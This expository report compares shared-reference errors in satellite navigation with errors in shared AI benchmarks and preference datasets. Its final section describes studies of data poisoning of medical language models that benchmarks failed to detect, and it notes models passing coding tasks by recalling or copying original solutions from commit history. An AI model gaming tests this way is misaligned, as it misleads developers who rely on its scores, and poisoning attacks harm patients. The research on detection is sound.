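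These results qualify the claim that shared errors go unnoticed. Interference often degraded the rover's solution enough for a user to notice, although the user may not know that the fault is at the base. A mistyped base coordinate is harder to notice. The rover adds the base coordinates last, so a small mistake in them does not stop it from getting a fix. This may be one reason the Californian error lasted ten weeks.

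### Checks at the source

A reference station can readily check its own data because its antenna does not move. Spanghero and Papadimitratos suggest that the station keep computing its position from the satellites, compare it with its surveyed coordinates, and mark its corrections as untrusted if the two differ by more than the uncertainty of the survey. The surveyed coordinates were established earlier, so interference with current signals cannot change them.

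However, the station has to do this calculation afresh. The commercial station in the experiments stopped updating its reported position once it had established its coordinates, so it continued to report the surveyed position even though its raw measurements led to a wrong one. Monitoring the reported position would therefore not have revealed the error. An error that changes only the station's time would also escape a position check, so Spanghero and Papadimitratos recommend monitoring the station's clock as well.

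SBAS and GBAS use several receivers. An SBAS station has two or three, so a fault in one makes it disagree with the others. The central site can also compare measurements from stations that observe the same satellite from different places. According to Inside GNSS, this kind of ground monitoring reduces the probability of an undetected satellite fault or similar anomaly to below 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Checking each correction separately protects users whichever satellites they can see. If the ground system checks only the position that all the corrections produce together, it can miss errors that cancel. Suppose that, in the clock example, two of the five corrections are wrong, one by +40 nanoseconds and the other by −40. A monitor that uses all five satellites gets a mean error of 0 and finds nothing wrong with the time. But if a building blocks a user's view of the satellite with the −40 error,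 that user gets a mean error of 10 nanoseconds.

Ground monitoring cannot detect errors that arise at the user's end, such as a signal that reaches a car after bouncing off a building. Such errors hardly matter for an aircraft high above any obstacle, but in a city they may be more common than satellite faults. According to Inside GNSS, ARAIM may be a necessary addition there. Several receivers cannot reveal a mistake in the software that processes all their measurements. The ground system also has no chance to check a false message that reaches the aircraft from another transmitter.

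A rover with access to several base stations can also compare them. Spanghero and Papadimitratos propose that it compute a solution from each station and ignore any station that disagrees with the majority. In California in 2019, this would probably have revealed a problem, because each faulty station had its own error. It would have missed the 2026 height bias if all the stations in the group were off by the same 6.5 cm, because they would have agreed with one another.

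### A limit on the size of corrections

A receiver can reject some false corrections because they are too large. A correction is meant to cancel a satellite's error, and GPS satellites rarely have large errors. Two satellites should almost never have large errors at once, given the operators' commitment and the record so far. So if an SBAS sends large corrections for several GPS satellites, the corrections are more likely to be wrong than the satellites.

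Walter and colleagues turn this into a test. For each GPS satellite j, the receiver checks whether

|uⱼ − m| > 4.42 √(aⱼ² + bⱼ²)

where uⱼ is the clock and orbit correction for that satellite, expressed as a change in the measured distance, and m is the median of all these corrections. The standard deviations aⱼ and bⱼ describe the expected error of the satellite, which the satellite itself broadcasts, and that of the correction, which the SBAS broadcasts. A normally distributed error exceeds 4.42 standard deviations about once in 100,000 times, the same figure as the committed fault rate of a GPS satellite.

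The receiver subtracts the median because an SBAS keeps its own time, which can differ from GPS time. This offset adds the same amount to every correction, and the receiver counts it as part of its own clock error, so it doesn't affect the position. A median works better than a mean here because one or two extreme values barely change it. But because the median is subtracted, the test cannot protect someone who uses the receiver as a clock. If every correction is wrong by 50 nanoseconds, the median is too, and subtracting it cancels the error.

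Suppose the corrections for five satellites are 3, 4, 4, 5 and 30 m, with a satellite accuracy of 2.4 m and a correction accuracy of 1 m. The threshold is then 4.42 × 2.6, or about 11.5 m. The median is 4 m, and only the last correction differs from it by more than the threshold, at 26 m. The receiver keeps using the SBAS, because one satellite may really have a large error, which the SBAS is meant to correct. If a second correction also differed from the median by more than the threshold, the receiver would drop this SBAS signal and switch to another. If there is no other, it should conclude that it can no longer trust SBAS corrections, according to Inside GNSS's *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact*.

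When a receiver is guiding a landing, the threshold is at most about 29 m for nearly all satellites. One very large false correction is still possible, so Walter and colleagues add a cap. The receiver leaves out a satellite if its correction exceeds the threshold and also differs from the median by more than 30 m. Only four events in eighteen years of GPS data could have triggered the cap, and the SBAS would very probably have marked those satellites as unusable anyway.

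False alarms seem unlikely. Walter and colleagues computed how many standard deviations each correction was from the median on a typical day. The alarm requires two satellites to exceed the threshold, so the second-largest value determines whether it is triggered. That value stayed below 1.3 for WAAS and below 1.5 for four other systems, and was just above 2 for GAGAN, the Indian system. The threshold of 4.42 leaves a wide margin, and Inside GNSS suggests manufacturers could use a much lower one to catch smaller errors.

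Even with the cap, the position can be badly wrong. A position error is usually less than three times the distance error that causes it, but the ratio depends on which satellites the receiver uses and how it weights them. In the worst cases that Walter and colleagues simulated, the ratio ranged from 10 to 50 on L1 and from 5 to 25 on L5, so a distance error of 30 m could still become a position error of 300 to 1,500 m on L1 or 150 to 750 m on L5. The test also does not cover some kinds of SBAS data, such as the ionospheric corrections on L1 and the corrections for Galileo satellites on L5.

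Still, the cap reduces the largest possible distance error by a factor of more than 20 on L1 and about 8 on L5, and existing receivers could adopt it through a software update. Similar limits have also caught accidental errors. Inside GNSS describes earlier work in which tighter limits on corrections detected some of the orbit errors that other monitors had difficulty finding after unannounced satellite manoeuvres.

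### Running RAIM without the corrections

RAIM becomes useful against a bad correction stream when the receiver runs it on the uncorrected measurements. The receiver then has two positions, one from SBAS and one from RAIM or ARAIM, each with its own protection level. If both protection levels hold, the true position is within the SBAS bound of the first position and within the RAIM bound of the second. The distance between the two positions can then be no greater than the sum of the bounds:

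|x_SBAS − x_RAIM| ≤ PL_SBAS + PL_RAIM

Walter and colleagues propose applying this test separately to the horizontal and vertical positions. If the positions are further apart than the sum of their protection levels, at least one of those levels must have failed. The satellites' own signals are assumed to be genuine, so the corrections are suspect.

The smallest error the test can catch depends on the RAIM bound. With GPS on one frequency, the horizontal RAIM protection level is below 250 m in most places, and the vertical one can exceed 500 m. Walter and colleagues add the SBAS bounds, which are at most 40 m horizontally and 50 m vertically where coverage is good, and get typical thresholds of about 300 m horizontally and 1 km vertically. ARAIM with GPS and Galileo on two frequencies allows the test to catch much smaller errors. In their simulation, its horizontal protection level is below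 40 m everywhere and its vertical one is below 100 m, which gives thresholds of less than 80 m and 150 m.

An SBAS position that passes could be wrong by more than the threshold. With horizontal bounds of 40 m each, the two positions can be 80 m apart and still pass. If the ARAIM position is itself 40 m from the truth in the same direction, the SBAS error is 120 m, three times the bound that the pilot relies on. This is pessimistic, because actual errors are usually much smaller than protection levels. The threshold is also generous because the two positions use many of the same satellite measurements, so they share many errors that cancel in the difference. Walter and colleagues expect that tighter thresholds are possible, but leave the calculation to future work.

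This comparison covers more kinds of error than the limit on corrections because it tests the position, whatever part of the SBAS data caused the error. But it requires the receiver to compute two solutions at once, which designers had previously wanted to avoid. Spanghero and Papadimitratos similarly recommend that an RTK rover first compute a position from its own measurements, then apply the corrections only if they improve it. In both schemes, false satellite signals at the receiver could make the corrected and uncorrected positions wrong together.

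### What authentication proves

Neither test that Walter and colleagues propose can guarantee that a false position stays within its protection level, so they also want SBAS providers to start authenticating their messages. A receiver could then reject messages from anyone else. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from the message, and the receiver checks that the code matches. Without the key, producing a matching code for a false message is practically impossible.

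In ICAO's draft, every sixth message carries a code that covers the five before it. The SBAS publishes the key needed to check this code only in a later message, when the key is no longer useful to a forger. The receiver has to store the data until then, which delays their use by 7 to 11 seconds.

An aircraft may need a warning sooner than that, so the draft allows a receiver to act immediately on unauthenticated data that increase a satellite's stated error, or on an unauthenticated message to stop using the service. The receiver must wait for authentication before acting on data that indicate greater reliability. Forged data of that kind could be far more dangerous than a forged warning, which could leave the aircraft without guidance.

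A valid authentication code, like the secure link between an RTK base and its rovers, proves where a message came from, not that the corrections in it are right. If a reference station has the wrong coordinates or the processing software contains an error, the provider will compute a valid code for the wrong correction. ICAO defines integrity by how far users can trust the information to be correct, and lists authentication codes as a separate function. Even proof of origin depends on the provider's key staying secret. The draft requires receivers to have a way to deselect a provider, which would be needed if someone stole its keys.

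Authentication can also cover only part of what a receiver uses. Galileo already authenticates the navigation data its satellites broadcast, such as their orbits. But the receiver measures distance from the signal's time of arrival, which authenticating the data does not protect. *First Galileo SAS Authenticated Time Solution* (Galan-Figueras, Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes a new Galileo service that authenticates the distance measurements as well. Together the two services make it much harder to imitate a satellite, but they would not stop a fault like the one in June 2012, when a real GPS satellite broadcast wrong orbit data.

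Authentication for SBAS is still some years away. ICAO's *Report on the Navigation Systems Panel Activities* (2026) gives June 2027 as the target for the panel to approve the SBAS standard. ICAO hopes it will apply from 2029, and Walter and colleagues expect it to take longer to reach equipment. The panel approved the standard for Galileo's navigation data in early 2026, but that standard still has to pass a further review. GBAS already has a simple authentication protocol, but it only indicates which message slots should contain data from a given ground station.

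### The GPS time error of January 2016

The GPS time error of 25 and 26 January 2016 would have passed any check of where the data came from, because the operators themselves sent the wrong data to the satellites. The US Air Force traced the error to a fault in ground software that appeared when the operators removed the oldest satellite from the constellation, and it found no sign of jamming or spoofing. *GPS Time Disruptions on 26-Jan-2016* (Mujunen, Aatrokoski and colleagues, 2016) reproduces the Air Force's press release in full.

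The wrong offset between GPS time and UTC made clocks about 13 microseconds wrong but did not affect positions. It affected many thousands of clocks, according to *The effects of the January 2016 UTC offset anomaly on GPS-controlled clocks* (Yao, Lombardi and colleagues, 2017). Mujunen and colleagues report that it severely disturbed the BBC's digital radio broadcasts, which rely on neighbouring transmitters keeping the same time to within microseconds.

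The first satellite began to broadcast the wrong value at 23:26 UTC on 25 January. Over the next eight hours, the operators loaded the same value into one satellite after another as part of their daily routine, without knowing it was wrong. Kovach and colleagues date the fifteenth satellite's first broadcast of it to 07:46. A series of reports from users alerted the operators, who by the Air Force's account confirmed at 07:49 that users were having trouble. They stopped the uploads, found the cause and had corrected all fifteen satellites by 13:11.

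One of the earliest warnings came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which keeps official time with its own atomic clocks. *2016 Report on GPS Time Transfer Activities at NIST* (Lombardi, 2016) recounts that the systems that monitor NIST customers' clocks alerted the institute by text message, and it told the operators within a few hours. Only about 10 of the roughly 80 receivers whose data NIST could examine had escaped the error. Receivers could have rejected the value as out of date, but evidently most of these did not.

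NIST's records also contain a real example of agreement hiding a shared error. NIST compares a distant clock with its own by having a GPS receiver at each end observe the same satellites, then subtracting the results so that GPS time cancels out. Lombardi reports that during the incident, these comparisons showed the error when only one of the two receivers had it, but looked normal when both did.

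The Metsähovi Radio Observatory in Finland, where Mujunen and colleagues work, was better able to tell which clock was wrong. Radio astronomers need very steady clocks to combine observations from telescopes around the world, so the observatory uses hydrogen masers, a type of atomic clock, and continuously compares them with four GPS receivers. On 26 January an automatic alarm warned that the maser time was off by 13.0 microseconds.

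The alarm gave the right number but identified the wrong clock as faulty, because its designers had wanted to detect a failing maser and had assumed that GPS time was correct. The records showed that the two masers in the comparison had run steadily throughout, while three of the four GPS receivers had jumped by 13 microseconds, not all at the same time. A hydrogen maser keeps time by the physics of hydrogen atoms, without GPS, so the agreement of the two masers was good evidence that the receivers were at fault. The staff also asked other observatories, which began to confirm the jumps within hours. Telescopes from Puerto Rico and Svalbard to China and Australia had recorded them.

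The observatory's alarm had compared the main maser with only one GPS receiver, so it missed the first jump, which occurred in another. The observatory then changed the alarm to check all four receivers and alert the staff if any of them differs from the maser by more than a microsecond. Another independent source of time that day was eLoran, a system that distributes time by radio from transmitters on the ground. Chronos Technology (2016), a British timing company, recorded no effect on it.

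Receivers could also have detected the problem by comparing the satellites' messages, because only some satellites were sending the wrong offset. Every user had at least one satellite in view with the correct offset, and the wrong value differed from it by 13,000 nanoseconds, while the correct values were within a few nanoseconds of each other. But a simple majority vote would have been risky, because half the constellation was broadcasting the wrong value by the end, and in some places most of the visible satellites may have been sending it.

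Kovach and colleagues recommend that the operators check each set of data before sending it to a satellite. They also call for better monitoring of what the satellites broadcast, so that the operators do not have to wait for users to report errors.

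## Which references do AI systems share, and what happened when they were wrong by accident?

AI developers share evaluation sets, preference data and data feeds. Some of the best-known evaluation sets and preference datasets have contained serious errors, apparently by accident. Comparing developers' results sometimes raised suspicion, but people found out what was wrong by reading individual questions, tests and answers, lately with help from AI agents. A programmer can read a test and notice that it checks for the wrong thing, for example. Users of satellite navigation can do little of this checking, because a surveyor can't see from a coordinate that it is a metre off.

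### Who supplies the references, and who uses them

People in industry and academia write evaluation sets in roughly equal numbers. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, studied the sets that 11 major AI developers highlighted when they announced new models in 2025. Of the people who wrote those sets, 43.9 per cent worked in industry and 39.0 per cent in academia. For sets published in 2025, the industry share was 49.3 per cent. Some developers therefore help write the tests on which their competitors report scores.

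Customers and journalists read the scores in announcements, but developers also use the sets in private. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that developers may run a set regularly while they build a model, to check its progress. A wrong key can then mislead a developer long before anyone publishes a score. Suppose a change to the training method lets a model answer ten more questions correctly, but the key is wrong on all ten. The score stays the same, and the developer may discard a change that worked.

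Preference datasets usually come from one research group or company, which lets anyone download them. Other developers use them to train reward models or to train a chatbot directly, so an error in the data affects the model itself, not just its score. A surveyor can recompute old results, but a developer who learns that a preference dataset was wrong has to train the model again. A few randomly reversed labels do little harm because the correct labels outnumber them. A consistent bias, such as the preference for confident answers in the earlier example, is more serious.

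Other AI systems, such as weather forecasting models, depend on a data feed each time they run. A few public weather centres, such as the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, combine observations from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations into an analysis, an estimate of the state of the atmosphere at one moment. Many AI forecasting models start from such an analysis. If the analysis placed a storm 100 km too far west, models from several companies would probably all start with the storm in the wrong place.

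Forecasters at least find out later what the weather was, but researchers often score a forecast against a later analysis from the same centre. If the centre misreads the data from one satellite every day, that analysis may contain the same mistake as the forecast. Readings from thermometers and rain gauges are better evidence, particularly if they come from stations whose data the centre did not use.

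### How concentrated the sharing is

Most evaluation sets are not shared between developers in any visible way. Baack and colleagues counted 231 sets in the announcements of 139 model releases, and 63.2 per cent of the sets appeared in the announcements of only one developer. Their figures give this distribution:

| Developers that highlighted the set | Number of sets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 63.2% |
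| 2 | 30 | 13.0% |
| 3 | 23 | 10.0% |
| 4 | 11 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.7% |
| 6 or more | 17 | 7.4% |

Of the sets, 89 (38.5 per cent) each appeared in only one model's announcement. An error in one of these would not affect competitors' published scores, but it would be harder to notice because no other developer has published a result for comparison.

The few popular sets appear in a large share of announcements. AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics contest, appeared in 46.8 per cent of them. The tenth most frequent set appeared in 24.5 per cent and the fifteenth in 16.0 per cent. Baack and colleagues also found that 74.5 per cent of announcements mentioned at least one of the five most popular sets that test general knowledge and reasoning. So most announcements rely on a set that many developers use, even though most sets are used by only one developer. Rankings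 differ somewhat by region. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, ranked first among American and European developers but eighth among Chinese ones.

Counting sets by name probably understates how much is shared, because some sets derive from others. MMLU is an older collection of multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects. MMMLU is a translation of its test questions, and MMLU-Pro is an extended version with harder questions and more answer choices per question. A wrong answer in MMLU's key could carry over into both, and a developer who saw similar scores on all three sets might mistake the similarity for independent confirmation.

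Developers also describe the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, but only 53.7 per cent of the announcements that Baack and colleagues examined presented it as a test of programming. Others listed it under headings such as "reasoning". An error in its answer key could therefore affect one company's programming score and another's reasoning score, and a reader would have little reason to connect them.

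These figures cover what companies chose to show the public in one year. Developers run many more tests internally, and Baack and colleagues left out technical reports and model cards, which describe a model's properties and safety tests in detail. Developers could have more tests in common than the announcements show.

### SWE-bench Verified: tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench Verified is an evaluation set of 500 tasks in which an AI model has to repair or extend real software. Baack and colleagues ranked it the seventh most popular set in their study, and the fourth most popular for closed models. Its tasks come from SWE-bench, a larger set published in 2023 and drawn from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives a bug report or feature request that the project's programmers had already dealt with, along with the code as it was before they changed it,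 and has to write the change itself.

Automatic tests serve as the answer key. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and others check that the change has not broken anything else. The model cannot see the tests, and its change must pass all of them. The project's programmers wrote the tests to check one particular repair, so a different repair that works equally well sometimes fails.

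OpenAI knew of this weakness in 2024. It had software engineers review 1,699 of the original tasks, three for each task, and kept 500 that they considered sound. By early 2026 the best score on these 500 had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

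They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the task description did not. One test for a tool called Pylint tried to import a function named `get_annotation`. The description never mentioned that name, so a model that solved the problem with a differently named function failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, a task from the mathematics library SymPy described one fault, but its tests came from a change that had repaired three. Models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 7 tasks had miscellaneous flaws.

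The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to tasks that o3 had found difficult. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4 per cent of the whole set. This is a minimum, because the engineers did not review the other 362 tasks. However, o3 had solved those reliably, so their tests accept at least some solutions. If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6 per cent. The best published score was already within three points of that.

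Some models passed flawed tasks because they had information that the descriptions left out. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from around Django 4.1, the version that introduced it.

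To see how widespread such contamination was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the set. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original repair or specific details of the task text word for word. This is strong evidence that each model was trained on at least some of the material, but it does not show how much that raised each model's score.

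Flawed tasks can distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models can each solve 90 per cent of the 418 tasks without a known flaw. If the first fails all 82 flawed tasks, it scores 75.2 per cent overall. If the second passes 31 of them because it remembers the original repairs, it scores 81.4 per cent. The second model looks clearly better although the two are equally good at programming, and someone who trusted the answer key would have no reason to doubt the result.

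Every developer who reported scores on the set inherited these errors. OpenAI used such results under its Preparedness Framework, the policy by which it tracks abilities that could become dangerous. Comparing the developers' scores did not reveal the errors, because most models fail both broken tests and very hard tasks. The slow progress led OpenAI to investigate, and the engineers could then tell the two apart by reading the tasks. Three reviewers per task had also read them in 2024 but missed many of these flaws. The second review had twice as many engineers on each task and could concentrate on the tasks where a model had trouble.

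Reviewers can at least use shared failures to decide where to look. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a statistical method that picked out suspect questions across nine evaluation sets, and 84 per cent of those questions turned out to be flawed. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports a similar search that used the shared answers of 12 models.

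### SWE-Bench Pro: how to score 80 per cent on a test that is 30 per cent broken

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. It suggested replacing it with SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer and more realistic programming tasks. OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in that set, and no model had reproduced a complete repair word for word. In July the company withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken.

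The company had examined the 731 tasks in the public part of the set. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious, based on each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts to solve it. Two separate reviews of those 286 followed. In one, AI agents inspected the project's code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the 731. In the other, five experienced software engineers formed their own opinion of each task before they looked at the filter's analysis, and they found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 per cent. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so both may have missed some broken tasks.

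Many of the flaws were similar in kind to those in SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space where the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

Yet the best models' pass rate on these 731 tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If nobody could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be 72.6 per cent by the agents' count and 65.9 per cent by the engineers'. The pass rate could exceed both limits because a task is broken when its result is unreliable, whether it fails correct solutions or passes incomplete ones. Overly strict tests and incomplete or misleading instructions tend to make correct solutions fail. Low-coverage tests, which check too little of what the task asks for, let incomplete solutions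 pass.

We can estimate roughly how many of the model's passes on broken tasks are explained by lenient tests. A score of 80.3 per cent means the model passed 587 tasks and failed 144. Even if every failure was on a broken task, the model must have passed at least 105 of the 249 tasks that the engineers considered broken. For 9.4 per cent of all tasks, or about 69, the fault the engineers named most often was low coverage. If the model passed all of these, at least 36 passes on broken tasks remain unexplained. With the agents' lower figures, the model passed at least 56 broken tasks, lenient tests account for up to 30, and 26 remain. The true remainder may be smaller, because the engineers often found several faults in one task, and some of the other broken tasks may also have had lenient tests.

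A model can also pass a strict test by doing what the original programmers did. Sometimes it can guess their choice from the style of the surrounding code. It may also remember the original solution, since OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis found that some models had copied the correct solution from the project's commit history, the record of past changes to its code.

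Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel in the total, as the two clock corrections of +40 and −40 nanoseconds did. The total score might then be about right even though many individual results are wrong, but it would be more accurate for some models than for others. A model that writes complete solutions in its own way loses marks on the strict tests and gains nothing from the lenient ones, while a model that writes incomplete solutions in the original programmers' style may do better on both.

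Anyone who followed OpenAI's recommendation or relied on rankings that included the set inherited these errors. Artificial Analysis had already removed it from its Coding Agent Index in mid-June and replaced it with another test, DeepSWE. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, immediately rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests.

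Comparing one system's results across different tests gave a useful hint here. Comparing several systems on SWE-Bench Pro alone would have suggested that Codex was weak, but Codex's results on other tests suggested that SWE-Bench Pro might be the outlier. Such a gap does not prove that a test is faulty, because a test can also give unusual results by measuring an ability that the others miss. Someone still had to look at how the models had arrived at their solutions.

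OpenAI did not name another replacement. It asked for new sets of tasks written by experienced programmers to test models. It also said that flaws have become easier to find because AI agents can now inspect tasks in much greater depth.

### UltraFeedback: top marks for very bad answers

The errors in UltraFeedback affected what models learned. UltraFeedback is a preference dataset that OpenBMB, a Chinese open-source group, published in 2023. It contains requests to a chatbot, several answers to each, and an AI model's assessment of every answer. Each assessment includes a written critique with an overall score, and separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty.

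In late 2023 Argilla, a company that made software for inspecting training data, loaded the dataset into its own tool and sorted the examples with the highest-rated answers first. Some of those answers were plainly bad. The staff then displayed the critiques next to the scores and found that the critiques were highly negative, while most of the scores were 10, the highest possible. They soon identified hundreds of such cases and later put the total at about 2,000.

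Developers often use such scores to pair a "chosen" answer with a "rejected" one. A common training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), then makes the model more likely to produce the chosen answer and less likely to produce the rejected one. An answer mistakenly scored 10 will usually become the chosen one, so the model learns to imitate an answer that the assessor had rated poorly.

Argilla found the same mismatch in the pairs used to train Zephyr, a small open chatbot from the AI company Hugging Face. Argilla reported the fault to OpenBMB and the Zephyr team, which ran an additional experiment to test Argilla's alternative way of choosing the better answers.

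That alternative ignored the faulty overall score and averaged the separate ratings. Argilla trained a chatbot called Notus on the new pairs, using Zephyr's training recipe, and reported that it did better than Zephyr on AlpacaEval, a common test for chatbots. This is only weak evidence of how much damage the wrong scores had done, because the new method changed the chosen answer in about half of all cases, far more than the faulty scores alone could explain. The improvement may have come mostly from a better way of combining the ratings. Argilla left open whether the overall scores, once corrected, would work better than the average.

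Comparing Zephyr with another chatbot trained on the same pairs would not have exposed the error. The evidence was in the dataset, where each wrong score appeared next to a critique that contradicted it. Similarly, the wrong GPS time value of January 2016 came with an outdated reference date. A reader could also judge the answers without the critique. A deliberate corruption might not leave such an obvious contradiction.

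UltraFeedback remains popular, and a later study suggests that developers who use it may inherit preferences that do not track safety, though this is harder to call an error. *Helpful or Safe?* used existing reward models to rescore 500 random pairs of answers from a version of the dataset that marks one answer in each pair as chosen and the other as rejected. Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a general-purpose reward model trained without UltraFeedback, scored the chosen answer higher in 73.0 per cent of pairs. A second general-purpose model did so in 74.6 per cent. A model trained to judge safety did so in only 45.2 per cent, slightly below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

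The paper concludes that the labels reflect a particular balance between helpfulness and safety. A model trained on them will tend to adopt that balance, even if its developer would have chosen a different one. Reading single examples is unlikely to reveal this, because each label may look reasonable on its own. The researchers saw it when they scored many pairs by a different standard. The result shows only that reasonable standards can favor different answers, not that the safety scorer was right and the dataset wrong.

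### FrontierMath: from 5 per cent to 42 per cent

FrontierMath is an evaluation set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. More than 60 mathematicians helped to develop it, and experts reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*). Second reviews of a random sample still found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

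Epoch AI's estimates of the error rate in FrontierMath stayed low for more than a year. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives the estimate at the original release as 7 per cent and reports known, uncorrected errors in only 2 per cent of problems. Epoch AI assumed 10 per cent to be cautious.

The true figure was much higher. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that humans would check them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42 per cent of problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

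A problem with a wrong answer in this key is easy to mistake for a hard one. The answers are mostly large numbers or complicated expressions, and the designers aimed to keep the chance of guessing one below 1 per cent. When a model's answer matches the key, the key is therefore very likely right. Wrong answers should be most common among the problems that no model has solved.

This affects a conclusion Epoch AI drew in October 2025. It had pooled all its test runs of models from several developers and found that 165 of 290 problems had been solved at least once. It guessed that no number of further runs would raise that share above 70 per cent. Because it estimated that 10 per cent of the problems contained errors, it concluded that about 20 per cent were probably beyond the models of the time. The later review found errors in 128 of the 300 problems at the same levels of difficulty. Depending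 on how many of these were among the unsolved problems, errors could explain much or even all of that apparent limit.

Comparing models would have been misleading here. Of the 165 solved problems, 140 had been solved in at least two separate groups of runs. Epoch AI took this as a sign that models from different developers have similar skills, which may well be true, but wrong answer keys would produce the same pattern, because every model that found the correct answer to a faulty problem would be marked wrong.

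Few users of the scores were in a position to notice, because Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems private to prevent contamination. OpenAI, which had paid for the set, was an exception, since under the original arrangement it owned 300 questions and could see most of the solutions. More readers might have found errors like the one in the public samples. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a reader points out that the first sample problem contained a formula that made no sense. The problem's author confirmed the mistake, though he thought it too strong to call the whole problem nonsense, and Epoch AI corrected the text.

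Epoch AI has since begun to audit other organisations' evaluation sets as well. Stewart (2026) announced the project, called Benchmark Reviews, in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

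## What do studies of deliberate poisoning show about detection?

In most published experiments on deliberate poisoning, the checks developers normally run did not detect it. Models trained on corrupted data usually scored about as well on standard benchmarks as clean models, and in one set of experiments their scores rose. A check against knowledge from outside the training data worked much better. Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratories, though. Some experiments also suggest that a corrupted source affects some models much more than others.

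### Medical misinformation that exam questions missed

In January 2025 *Nature Medicine* published a study of medical misinformation by Alber and colleagues. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital group where the researchers work, they simulated an attack on the medical content of the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models, the AI models behind chatbots. Misinformation making up as little as 0.001 per cent of the training data, or one part in 100,000, significantly increased the risk of harmful medical answers. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, put the increase in harmful answers at 4.8 per cent. The models' benchmark scores did not change.

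Medical benchmarks consist largely of exam questions, and they can miss such damage when few of the questions concern the subject of the misinformation. Suppose a clean model answers 60 per cent of a benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly, including 3 of the 5 on that subject. A poisoned model that gets all 5 wrong but otherwise answers the same would score 0.3 percentage points lower. That drop would not stand out, because the score already has a standard error of about 1.5 points due to the choice of questions.

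The researchers also checked models' answers against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The check flags any answer containing a link that the graph does not support. In a simulation, it caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content. It works with any model and runs on consumer hardware.

The check also raised false alarms. Artsi and colleagues report an F1 score of 85.7 per cent, which combines the share of harmful content the check caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. Since the check caught about 92 per cent of harmful content, this score implies that about 80 per cent of its alarms were correct. It flagged about 23 harmless passages for every 92 harmful ones it caught.

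This ratio would be worse in ordinary use, where harmful answers are rarer. If half of the passages in the test were harmful, the check must have flagged about 23 per cent of the harmless ones. With the same error rates and only 1 harmful answer in 100, it would flag about 24 harmless answers for each harmful one it caught. A doctor who reviewed every alarm would read nearly a quarter of the model's answers.

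The knowledge graph could reveal the damage because its facts did not come from the corrupted training data. Like a surveyor's old mark, it is an independent check. But people build these graphs from medical literature, which can itself contain false claims. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, by Yang, Xu and colleagues, investigates whether someone could corrupt the graphs too.

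Benchmarks also failed to show the damage in a study of fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training on selected examples that follows the main one. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, models fine-tuned on poisoned data scored about as well on three standard sets of medical questions as models fine-tuned on clean data. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark performance alone cannot be the main evidence that a medical model is safe, and recommends also comparing models' answers with biomedical databases.

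Even when hospital staff notice harmful answers, they may misidentify the cause. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* warns that staff can mistake a defect from training for an attack on the running system. Similarly, the Finnish observatory's alarm indicated a fault in an atomic clock in 2016 when the error was in GPS time.

### Does more clean data dilute the poison?

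Earlier experiments used a fixed percentage of poisoned training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a large model, that would be an unrealistic amount of text for an attacker to supply. A developer might therefore hope that a little bad data would matter less in a larger training set, just as private errors average out when a surveyor takes more measurements.

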